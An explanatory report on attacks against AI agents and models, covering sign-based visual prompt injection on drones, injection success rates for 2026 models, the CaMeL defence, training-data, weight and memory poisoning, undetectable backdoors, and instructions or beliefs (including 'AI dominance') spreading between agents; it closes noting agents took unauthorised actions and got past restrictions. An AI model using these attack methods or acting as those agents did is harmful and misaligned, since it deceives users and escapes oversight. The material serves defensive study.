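In a simulated emergency landing, researchers had a drone choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof until they put a "safe to land" sign on the debris-covered one, which it then chose in 92% of flights.

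An attacker's choice of words can matter more than the design. In another simulated task, a drone had to find a particular police department's patrol car, and the attacker labelled a different car with the department's name. Using GPT-4o, the drone accepted the wrong car in 92% of images when the researchers had optimised the colours, and in 87% when they used well-chosen words in a plain style. But on still images of the landing task, a plain sign worked only 26% of the time, compared with 73% for an optimised one.

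An officer watching the drone's video might also believe a false police marking, so much of the exposure to that sign is inherited. But no sensible driver would hit a stationary car because of a sign on its back, so the exposure to the "proceed onward" sign is added. If the company replaced the repair-order agent's image model with a vision-language model, the agent would have the same problem, since someone could hang a sign on a pylon saying its insulators had passed inspection.

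GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may resist signs better, but images remain a weak point. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that most of Claude Haiku 5.5's remaining vulnerability was in graphical computer use, where a model operates a computer through its screen. The model was released in October.

### How often injections succeed against 2026 models

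The security company Gray Swan runs the most widely quoted tests, using attacks from competitions in which more than 23,000 people try to break AI systems. In December 2026 it launched a public tracker. It says it pays for these public tests itself, although it also runs private ones for AI companies (Gray Swan, 2026). iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* give the first results. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives results from a Gray Swan test earlier in the year, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Anthropic's tests of agents that use a web browser, and VentureBeat reports on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, from February.

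| Model | Test | Attempts | Added safeguards | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan, December | Up to 15 | Not reported | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan, December | Up to 15 | Not reported | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan, December | Up to 15 | Not reported | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan, December | Up to 15 | Not reported | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, summer | 1 | Not reported | 0.2% |
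| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, summer | Up to 15 | Not reported | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, summer | Up to 15 | Not reported | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not reported | None | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not reported | Two layers | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | None | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | None | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Up to 200 | None | 78.6% |
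| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Up to 200 | Yes | 57.1% |

The best models have become much more resistant to prompt injection. In November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers in a Gray Swan test succeeded against that model 33.6% of the time within ten attempts. The attacks may have differed between tests, but a fall from about a third to roughly 2% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

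The choice of model now matters a great deal. The two models with the worst December results, Kimi and Nemotron, are open-weight, which means companies can download and run them themselves, but may also have to supply their own safeguards. The power company might well prefer such a model, to keep details of its network off other firms' servers, and would then need to limit much more strictly what its agent can do.

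An attack's success depends just as much on the setting. No attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but most attackers who kept trying succeeded when the model worked through a graphical interface. A single success rate for the model would have hidden this difference.

The two layers that protected Claude Opus 5 scan incoming text for hidden instructions and check risky actions before they take effect. No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, but if these were a random sample of real attacks, that result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Some safeguards help less. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser against an attacking program that adapted over 100 attempts, the original safeguards reduced the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%. An improved set reduced it to 1.4%.

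Tests also go out of date. OpenAI's latest models had already reached top scores on the commonly used tests, according to the company's *GPT-Red* (2026), which presents a model trained to find successful injections so that OpenAI can train other models to resist them. Yet that summer, injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in a fifth of cases on Gray Swan's harder test. A near-perfect score may therefore mean only that the attacks were weak.

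### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Training and filters make injections succeed less often. Designers can also build the agent so that some injections fail even if they fool the model.

Reddy and Gujral recommend a strict partition between outside text and trusted text, for example with tags around outside emails and an instruction never to obey anything inside the tags. The tags may help, but the partition isn't strict, because the model still reads everything in one sequence and may ignore the instruction. A strict partition has to keep outside text away from the model that chooses the actions.

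In 2023 Willison proposed doing this with two models, one that has tools and never sees untrusted text, and one that reads the text and has no tools. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google and ETH Zurich, developed the idea into a system called CaMeL, which they published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. In the notation used above, it replaces the single calculation M(s, u, d) with

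plan = P(s, u)

action = plan(Q(d)).

A planning model receives the developer's instructions and the user's request, and writes a short program. A separate reading model receives the untrusted data and can only return values, such as a date or a part number, to fill gaps in the program. This restores something like the protection of a parameterised query, because the structure of the command is fixed before the data arrives.

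The company would ask the repair-order agent to file an order for each damaged insulator, using the part number in the maintenance notes. P would write a program that goes through the damaged insulators, gets each part number from Q and files an order. If a note contains an instruction to cancel all open orders, Q may be completely deceived, but it has no tool for cancelling anything and the program contains no step that does so.

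Even when the steps are fixed, an attacker can still tamper with the values. If the program emails a report to an address found in the notes, an attacker can plant a false address there and receive the report. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which labels every value with its origin and with who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the developer's rules, such as "never send maintenance records to an address that came from a note". This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, since the permission depends on where each part of a request came from.

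If the interpreter and rules are correct, untrusted text can't add a tool call to the program or send labelled data somewhere the rules forbid, no matter how persuasive the text is or how many times the attacker tries. False data can still cause harm within those rules. A note with the wrong part number still produces an order for the wrong part, and if the program skips insulators that a crew has recently replaced, a false note can make it skip one that wasn't replaced. The rules must also cover every route by which data can leave. In EchoLeak, data left when a browser displayed an image, a route that a developer could easily miss by thinking only of email.

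CaMeL completed 77% of the 97 simulated office, banking and travel tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. It also used nearly three times as many tokens. Somebody has to write the rules, and if the system asks the user to approve every doubtful action, the user may soon approve everything without checking.

Tasks suffer most when the data determines what to do next. An assistant told to "deal with whatever my manager's email asks for" can't plan before reading the email, and if the planning model reads it, the protection is lost. Many people want agents for this sort of open-ended work, which may be one reason companies still rely heavily on training and filters. There is also little evidence on which safeguards work against which attacks. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 pairings of an attack with a proposed safeguard in the literature, of which researchers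 had directly tested only 278.

The power company would lose little by separating instructions from data. Its agent does the same job every night, so an engineer could check the program once, reuse it, and use the language model only to find part numbers in untidy notes. The agent would have hardly any autonomy left, but it probably never needed much to file repair orders.

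## Attacks on training data, model weights and memory

If the power company fixes its agent's program in advance, tonight's emails can't change the steps the agent takes. But the agent still acts on the image model's labels, "damaged" and "intact". If someone tampered with the photographs used to train that model, the tampering won't appear in the company's security logs, because they start after it happened.

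Poisoning means tampering with training data, stored memory or reference documents so that later behaviour changes. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, keep the effects of the data used to train them, so the attack surface includes every point at which someone could have altered the data or the weights before the system ran. An attacker may need access only once, because the tampering can keep affecting the system after that access ends.

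### Who can write to each stage, and how long the effect lasts

| Stage | Who can write to it | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Collected data | Anyone who can edit a web page that a developer copies, or mark a pylon before the photographer arrives | As long as anyone uses a model trained on that copy |
| Labels | Employees and contractors who label the examples | Until someone corrects the labels and retrains the model |
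| Pretrained weights | The original developer, a hired training service, or anyone who can replace the file | Until someone replaces the model; the effect may survive further training |
| Fine-tuning | The company, its contractors, and sometimes users whose feedback becomes training data | Until the company returns to an earlier version |
| Updates | The vendor, or anyone who breaks into its update channel | Until someone restores a clean version |
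| Retrieval documents | Anyone who can add or edit a maintenance note | Until someone deletes the document |
| Long-term memory | Anyone whose text the agent reads and then saves | Until someone deletes the entry and any notes the agent based on it |

Web data is the easiest for an attacker to reach. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues pointed out that many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and some of the domains on them had expired. An attacker could have spent about $60 on enough domains to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. Wikipedia is vulnerable because developers usually train on periodic snapshots of the site, so a false edit made just before a snapshot stays in the copy even if a volunteer removes it from the site minutes later.

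A contractor who labels randomly chosen cracked insulators "intact" makes the image model less accurate overall, and the company's tests should reveal this. Mislabeling only the cracked insulators with a certain mark beside them is harder to detect, because the model would still perform normally in tests on ordinary photographs.

Few companies train a large model from nothing. They download pretrained weights and fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples for the job. Tampering can survive this. In 2017 Tianyu Gu and colleagues trained a model to misread stop signs that had a small sticker on them, and the sticker still caused a large drop in accuracy after they had retrained the model on Swedish signs. (A model file can also hide executable code, which is a conventional problem.)

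Updating a system exposes the earlier stages to attack again, especially if the system learns from its users. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016 because users had got it to post abuse.

Maintenance notes and an agent's saved memories don't change the weights, so deleting them works, provided that somebody knows which ones to delete.

Some of these routes amplify an existing exposure, and others add a new one. A dishonest supplier can hide a backdoor in an ordinary program or in a model. An engineer has some chance of finding the one in the program by reading the code, so the one in the model is likely to last longer, and this exposure is best classed as amplified. The risk that a stranger slips a few photographs into a training set is an added exposure, because fixed code doesn't learn from photographs.

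### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Let f be the model that honest training would have produced, f̃ the model that the company actually receives, and T the operation that adds the trigger to an input. Then

f̃(x) = f(x) for ordinary inputs x

f̃(T(x)) = y*, the output the attacker chose.

For the power company, T might be painting a blue dot on a pylon, and y* the label "intact". The attacker needs the first line to hold as well as the second, because a model that did badly on ordinary photographs would fail the company's acceptance tests. In practice, it is enough for the two models to agree on nearly all ordinary inputs.

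A backdoor is a weakness the attacker chose in advance, whereas an adversarial example exploits one that training left by accident and that the attacker has to search for. The same blue dot triggers the backdoor on every insulator.

In an ordinary program, a backdoor has to be somewhere in the instructions, perhaps as a line that accepts a second, secret password. The program that runs a neural network only does arithmetic on the weights and the input. The models f and f̃ use the same program and differ only in their weights. There may be billions of weights, and usually no single one corresponds to the blue dot.

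Random testing doesn't help much either. A trigger of three words drawn from 10,000 common ones could be any of a trillion sequences, so a million random tests would cover a millionth of them. Auditors can do better by using the model's weights to search for a small change that pushes many different inputs towards the same output. This finds some simple triggers but isn't guaranteed to find every trigger.

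### The study of 250 poisoned documents

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of typical length, so large models would be very hard for an outsider to poison.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of a computing budget. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. They also trained the two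 smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger but otherwise write normally. They measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

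The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text but was no better protected. One likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn. Another may be that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to correct what the model has learned about it.

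The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German. In a fine-tuning test, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had very little effect on the backdoor.

Producing gibberish is only a nuisance, though, and is probably one of the easier behaviours to plant. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough to make a model write insecure code for one particular company. The largest model in the study was small compared with today's leading models.

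Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. However, Evan Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that some backdoors survived safety training, especially in larger models, although they had not planted theirs during pretraining.

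The study also began with the poisoned documents already in the training data. A real attacker has to put them there, which seems feasible, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's group that someone could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. The documents must then pass the developer's filters. Pages that end in random tokens should be easy to filter out, but pages that teach a subtler behaviour might look ordinary. The result removes a reason to think that size protects a model, but it is not evidence that anyone has poisoned a commercial model.

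### A backdoor that cannot be detected

Someone who trains the whole model can do much more than someone who slips documents into its training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model passes every accuracy test. But the trainer keeps a secret key and can use it to change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The paper proves that such backdoors can be undetectable, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

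Their most general method uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can produce a signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge one. The trainer adds a signature checker to the model and treats part of each input as a message m and the rest as a possible signature z:

f̃(m, z) = y* if z is a valid signature of m, and f(m, z) otherwise.

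To trigger the backdoor, the trainer replaces z with a real signature. Without the secret key, nobody can find even one input on which f̃ and f differ, even after seeing other people's doctored applications. This requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse and which nearly all of modern cryptography also needs. However, an auditor with access to the weights may notice the signature checker, even without being able to trigger it.

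Another method hides the backdoor from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It works on a simple network that computes many features of an input x, each of the form

cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where g is a list of random weights and b is a random number. Honest training draws these at random, leaves them alone, and learns only how much each feature should count. The answer depends on whether the weighted total is positive or negative. A dishonest trainer picks a secret k and draws each g so that g·k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The total changes sign as well, and so does the answer.

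The weights look random to anyone who doesn't know k. Telling them apart from honestly generated ones would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem, which is at least as hard as finding unusually short steps between points in a lattice, a regular grid in a very large number of dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for a more common kind of network. That version depends on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis, a statistical problem, rather than on lattice problems.

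This method lets the trainer use the correct data and algorithm and tamper only with the random numbers. A bank that demands proof of honest training must therefore also ensure that the random numbers haven't been tampered with, for instance by supplying them itself. That works when the bank is only renting computing power, but it is much harder when the bank is also paying for the trainer's expertise and can't specify the algorithm itself.

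The proof for the hidden-key method covers networks whose first layer stays random, but most modern networks train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive such training. Anyone who sees a single input before and after k is added can recover k by subtraction. The signature backdoor is sturdier, as Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can rebuild any network, with one additional layer, so that further training by the usual method doesn't change it.

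The bank could also try to disable a backdoor without finding it, by running the model on several copies of each application, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. This masks a trigger that is small compared with the noise. A trainer who expects this defense can use a larger trigger, and too much noise makes the model useless.

### A limit on what poisoned data can do

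Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an outsider who can only poison data cannot plant a backdoor this strong, at least through labels. If training on labelled examples produces a model that recognises the trigger, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training procedure and recover the rule that decides what counts as a trigger. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training fails as well.

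Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters matched the proof. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when it was hard.

The defender, however, needs examples already known to contain the trigger. A company has none if its model's backdoor has never been triggered, so the result is more useful for investigating an attack than for preventing one. It also doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights directly or design the training inputs around a secret. Still, it suggests that a company should worry more about who trained its model than about who wrote the web pages in the training data.

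### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that unreleased Claude models had found. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems faster than earlier methods when the lattices are large enough. One of the undetectable backdoors depends on lattice problems being hard, so the algorithm raises the question of whether that backdoor is still undetectable.

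The new algorithm works on structured lattices, whose additional algebraic regularity makes encryption efficient. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*, the Ethereum co-founder observed that the attack affects the "ring" and "module" forms of learning with errors but not the plain form. But the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have this structure. If anything, its assumption looks slightly safer than before. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices.

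The signature backdoor would still work even if lattice cryptography were completely broken, because the trainer can use another kind of signature. A trainer who had chosen a scheme based on structured lattices would face a remote, theoretical problem. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a co-author of the backdoor theorem, said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack on encryption matters only if there are quantum computers at least as large as the Earth.

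A practical attack on unstructured lattices would threaten encryption that relies on them, but it would also let the bank tell whether the weights had been tampered with.

### Poisoned memory

Some agents save notes in one session and retrieve them in later ones. A prompt injection stops affecting the agent when the session ends, unless the agent has saved it. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory. The instruction then caused the app to send the user's later conversations to an outside server.

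*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides memory poisoning attacks into three stages, which are writing, retrieval and use. For example, a landowner might email a power company's agent to say that crews have agreed to leave pylons 40 to 60 alone until spring. The agent saves a summary. Weeks later, it retrieves that summary when checking its notes on pylon 52 and files no repair order. Because the agent wrote the summary, it may contain none of the attacker's own words, so a filter that looks for suspicious wording could easily miss it.

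A poisoned note in memory also gives an attacker repeated chances to influence the agent, while an email that the agent reads once and forgets gives only one. If the agent has a 5% chance of retrieving the note on any given night, and the nights are independent, the chance that it retrieves the note at least once in 60 nights is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six classes of memory poisoning on two agents, and the attacks succeeded 50.46% of the time on average. They worked better on agents that read and wrote memory more readily, and existing defences against prompt injection gave only partial protection. Because the average combines such different attacks, it is a weak guide to how vulnerable any one agent is.

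In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) built 155 tasks that each span several sessions and tested five memory systems on them. Attackers could poison all five, but the effect on the agent's later behaviour varied substantially, so a designer's choice of memory system matters.

Agents often fetch memories without checking where they came from. The power company's software could record the source of each note, ignore notes from outside emails when deciding on repairs, and delete old notes. The agent would lose some useful notes, but an engineer could enter them again.

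### What signatures and records can show

A developer can sign a file of model weights. The signature establishes that the file came from the holder of the key and that nobody has changed it since, just as Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* explains for identity credentials. If an attacker replaces the image model on a download site or in the box on the substation roof, the drone can detect the change and refuse to load the file. But the signature is still valid if the model already had a backdoor when the developer signed it.

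A provenance record lists where the data came from, who labelled it, and which earlier model the developer started from. If the power company learns that a contractor took bribes in March, it can use the record to find the photographs that contractor labelled and every model trained on them. The record doesn't show whether the labels are right. If the record also includes a digital fingerprint of each picture, the developer can tell when the picture at a listed web address has changed, which would defeat the expired-domain attack. A fingerprint would not have caught the false Wikipedia edit, because the text was already false when the developer recorded it.

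For an agent's memory, signatures establish even less. The agent itself writes the poisoned note, so its signature would be genuine.

Signatures are also only as secure as the cryptography behind them. ML-DSA, one of the new US standards for digital signatures, uses structured lattices. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, the cryptographer Vadim Lyubashevsky says that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what the new attack needs against the standard's lowest security level. A company that wants its signatures to stay secure for decades could add a second signature using SLH-DSA, a standard that doesn't use lattices. Biometric Update notes that the attack doesn't affect SLH-DSA.

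The power company can best protect the stages it controls. It can have two people label each photograph independently, and it can keep old versions of the model to return to. It mostly has to trust the developer of any weights it downloads. Having an engineer recheck a random sample of photographs each month would show whether the model misses cracks in general, but the sample would probably not include the one pylon with a blue dot.

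## Emergent behaviour and failures that spread between agents

A drone that passes every test on its own can still cause problems in a group. Suppose the power company buys 40 self-routing drones and programs each to back away from any other drone it meets. Two drones that arrive at the same pylon might both retreat, return and retreat again until their batteries run low, even though neither has a bug. This standoff is an example of emergent behaviour, which arises from interaction between the parts of a system and is not specified in any one of them.

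Emergent behaviour can be useful or harmful, and Atkinson gives the flocking of birds and traffic jams as examples of each. It becomes a security exposure when an attacker can trigger or steer it. If the drones get stuck only by chance, the company has a reliability problem, but it also has a security problem if a stranger can make them retreat all night by flying a toy drone near a pylon. The stranger can do this without taking over any of the drones, whereas Atkinson worried in 2015 about an attacker who took over one agent in a group and used it to set off harmful behaviour in all the others.

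### Feedback between pricing and trading programs

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on how flies develop. Eisen watched the prices for several days and worked out that each seller was setting its price from the other's. One charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, to be slightly cheaper. The other charged 1.270589 times its rival's, perhaps because it had no copy and planned to buy the rival's if an order came in. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so that

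price after n rounds = starting price × 1.268ⁿ.

A book that starts at $100 passes $23 million after 52 rounds. The real price peaked at about $23.7 million before somebody corrected it.

Slightly undercutting a rival is normal, and so is adding a markup, but together they make prices grow without limit whenever the two multipliers have a product greater than 1. Nobody attacked the booksellers, but each program took its input from a public price that any other seller could influence. A dishonest competitor could have listed a copy for $1, waited for an undercutting program to follow, and bought that seller's stock. A minimum and maximum price would have prevented both problems. Neither program needed a learned model to fail this way, though a person setting prices by hand would surely have stopped well short of a million dollars.

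Trading programs can form similar loops much faster. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index was briefly down about 9% on the day and recovered most of the loss within the hour. The two US market regulators traced the crash to a nervous market and one large sale. A mutual fund was using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The futures exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

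US prosecutors later charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone could accept them. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders, but economists dispute how much those orders mattered that day. In a clearer case from 2013, attackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. S&P 500 shares lost about $136 billion in value within minutes, then quickly regained it. Human traders read the post too, but programs that trade on headlines probably caused much of the fall. The account takeover was a conventional attack, and the programs greatly amplified its effect.

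### Instructions and errors that pass between agents

Language-model agents can affect one another more directly, because they read each other's messages and files. A prompt injection that succeeds against one agent may therefore reach others that no outsider can write to. Mistakes can spread in the same way without an attacker. If one of the power company's agents writes that an insulator is "probably intact" and a second agent shortens this to "intact" in a summary, the summary gives the agent that orders repairs no indication of the uncertainty.

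*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured how well beliefs spread among six agents working on a shared coding project. The researchers gave one agent instructions to convert the others to a belief, such as the importance of protecting whales or the dominance of AI over people. A language model had rewritten these instructions over many rounds, keeping the versions that spread best. The researchers counted an agent as converted only if its memory file at the end clearly promoted the belief.

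The belief in AI dominance spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs spread more easily. Adoption was low when the first agent could message only one other, because the recipient then had to persuade the rest. Converted agents talked about harmful actions more often than they took them. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune, although an adaptive attacker could look for wording that gets around the warning.

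A simple calculation gives the point at which such a belief takes off. Let p be the chance that a converted agent converts another agent it meets, and let c be the number of agents it meets. Each converted agent then produces, on average,

R = c × p

new ones. The belief tends to spread when R is greater than 1, or equivalently, as Papadopoulos and colleagues put it, when agents meet more than 1/p others. When R is below 1, one converted agent leads to an average total of 1/(1 − R), including itself.

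Suppose p is 20%. If each agent meets ten others, R is 2, and the sixth round of meetings produces about 64 new converts. If each agent meets only four others, R is 0.8, and the belief dies out after reaching five agents on average. Both calculations assume that every meeting is with a new agent and that p stays the same. In longer chains of agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the message often kept spreading while its content changed. For example, an appeal for AI rights turned into a general practice of treating other agents kindly and asking them to do the same.

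Other experiments have spread instructions that would directly help an attacker. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), the goal in one planted file spread to 98% of assistants running DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 85% of those running GPT-OSS-120B. Almost all the affected assistants also sent files to the attacker's server. The goal got lost mainly when affected assistants wrote new files, only 69% of which repeated the planted belief. Assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna or Kimi K2.6 repeated it about half as often.

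*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the whole attack, including its spread to other agents, succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials on unmodified copies of OpenClaw. Blocking the harmful command did not always stop the instruction from spreading. An agent could then carry the instruction without doing any damage until someone gave it wider permissions. Running each agent in a temporary environment that could not change the host computer's settings reduced the complete attack's success rate to zero in the cases tested.

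An agent may also continue another agent's harmful work without receiving a persuasive message. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested four model set-ups on 20 scenarios. The agents did harm in 0% to 5% of ordinary tasks, but in 40% to 95% when they took over a task that had already gone wrong. The rates for these takeovers were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers directly asked for the same harmful act. An agent that refuses a harmful request may therefore carry it out when it looks like work already in progress. However, the researchers generated the unsafe work with a model modified to misbehave and inserted it themselves, so the experiment measures how susceptible agents are, not how often such behaviour would spread on its own.

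The evidence on spread between agents is still limited. Only 4 of the 98 sources that Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed came from their search for attacks of this kind. They stopped collecting sources in July 2026, and at least three of these experiments appeared in August and September, so the figure is slightly out of date. But the experiments took place in simulations or isolated test systems, and most began with an agent or file that the researchers had already compromised, so they provide little evidence of how often an outsider could compromise one.

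### One flaw in 100 systems

Systems that never communicate can still fail together if they run the same model, because they may share its mistakes just as copies of ordinary software share bugs. Suppose two fleets each have 100 drones, and each drone has a 1% chance of failing on a given night. If the drones in the first fleet fail independently, all 100 are extremely unlikely to fail on the same night. If failures in the second fleet come from a single shared flaw that affects either every drone or none, there is a 1% chance each night that the whole fleet fails.

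| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no drone fails | 36.6% | 99% |
| Chance that more than five fail | 0.05% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

If every failed drone costs the company $1,000, the expected loss is $1,000 a night for either fleet. The shared flaw does more damage if the cost per drone rises with the number of failures. A company with five recovery crews can easily collect one lost drone, but losing all 100 might stop inspections for months. The shared flaw would cause a loss of all 100 once every 100 nights on average, whereas independent failures would essentially never cause one.

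Sharing one model across the drones is even riskier under deliberate attack. An attacker who finds an image that fools the model can use it against every drone on the same night. If the drones ran 100 unrelated models, the attacker might need to repeat the search many times.

Copies are also poor backups. If three independent models each misjudge 1% of insulators and the company goes with the majority, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time:

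3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

If three copies always make the same mistakes, the error rate stays at 1%. Buying from three suppliers should help, but probably less than this calculation suggests. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. They found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

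In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road. Waymo explained that its cars could treat a dark signal as an all-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. So many cars asked at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars held up traffic. A rule that was sensible for one car overloaded the staff when a whole fleet followed it. Although this failure was accidental, an attacker able to black out part of a city could have caused it deliberately.

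### How far emergent behaviour can be predicted

Atkinson claims that nobody can predict emergent behaviour by analysing anything smaller than the whole system. Part of the reason is that there are far too many combinations of states to check. If each of 40 drones can be in just ten states, the group has 10⁴⁰ possible combinations. Atkinson thinks the best anyone can do is measure trends in the whole system that may make it more predictable.

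An engineer who read only one of the booksellers' pricing programs would have found nothing wrong, so Atkinson is right that studying the parts separately isn't enough. But anyone who had both formulas and knew that the programs read each other's prices could have quickly predicted the result. Knowing the parts and how they connect is sometimes enough, at least when both are simple. Predicting the result is much harder with language models, because nobody can write their responses as a short formula.

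A developer can look for these failures by simulating the group. If the power company simulated 3,000 nights and saw no standoffs between drones, it could be 95% confident that the true rate of standoffs was below about 0.1% a night under the simulated conditions. An attacker would look for conditions outside the simulation, such as a toy drone beside a pylon. Small changes to the group can matter too. The instructions that Papadopoulos and colleagues developed on a fully connected group worked much less well when the researchers changed which agents could message each other. A good simulation can reveal failures and help estimate how common they are, but it can't rule out failures in conditions that nobody thought to simulate.

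Restricting communication can give a firmer guarantee. Suppose the company divides its 40 drones into four groups of ten and blocks all messages between groups. A harmful instruction that enters one group can then reach at most ten drones by message. The company can rely on this limit without predicting how the drones would respond to the instruction.

The guarantee holds only if the block works. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents and found that in one of them, two supposedly separate environments could exchange data under the default settings. Turning off the receiving environment's network connection stopped this. Agents can also influence each other without exchanging messages, as the booksellers' programs did, and four separate groups of drones would still share the same airspace and image model. Blocking messages also prevents agents from helping each other.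 Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which defences that slowed the spread of malicious instructions also made agents worse at working together.

Limits on the outcome are useful when agents have to communicate. A maximum price stops a runaway book price whatever caused it, and a pause in trading gives people time to intervene. The power company could cap the number of repair orders its agents file in one night. It would have to set the cap high enough for a real storm, and an attacker could still do harm below it.

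### Harmful actions that nobody requested

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had taken harmful or unauthorised actions that no person, including any attacker, had asked for. In OpenAI's incident and some of Anthropic's, agents got past technical restrictions.

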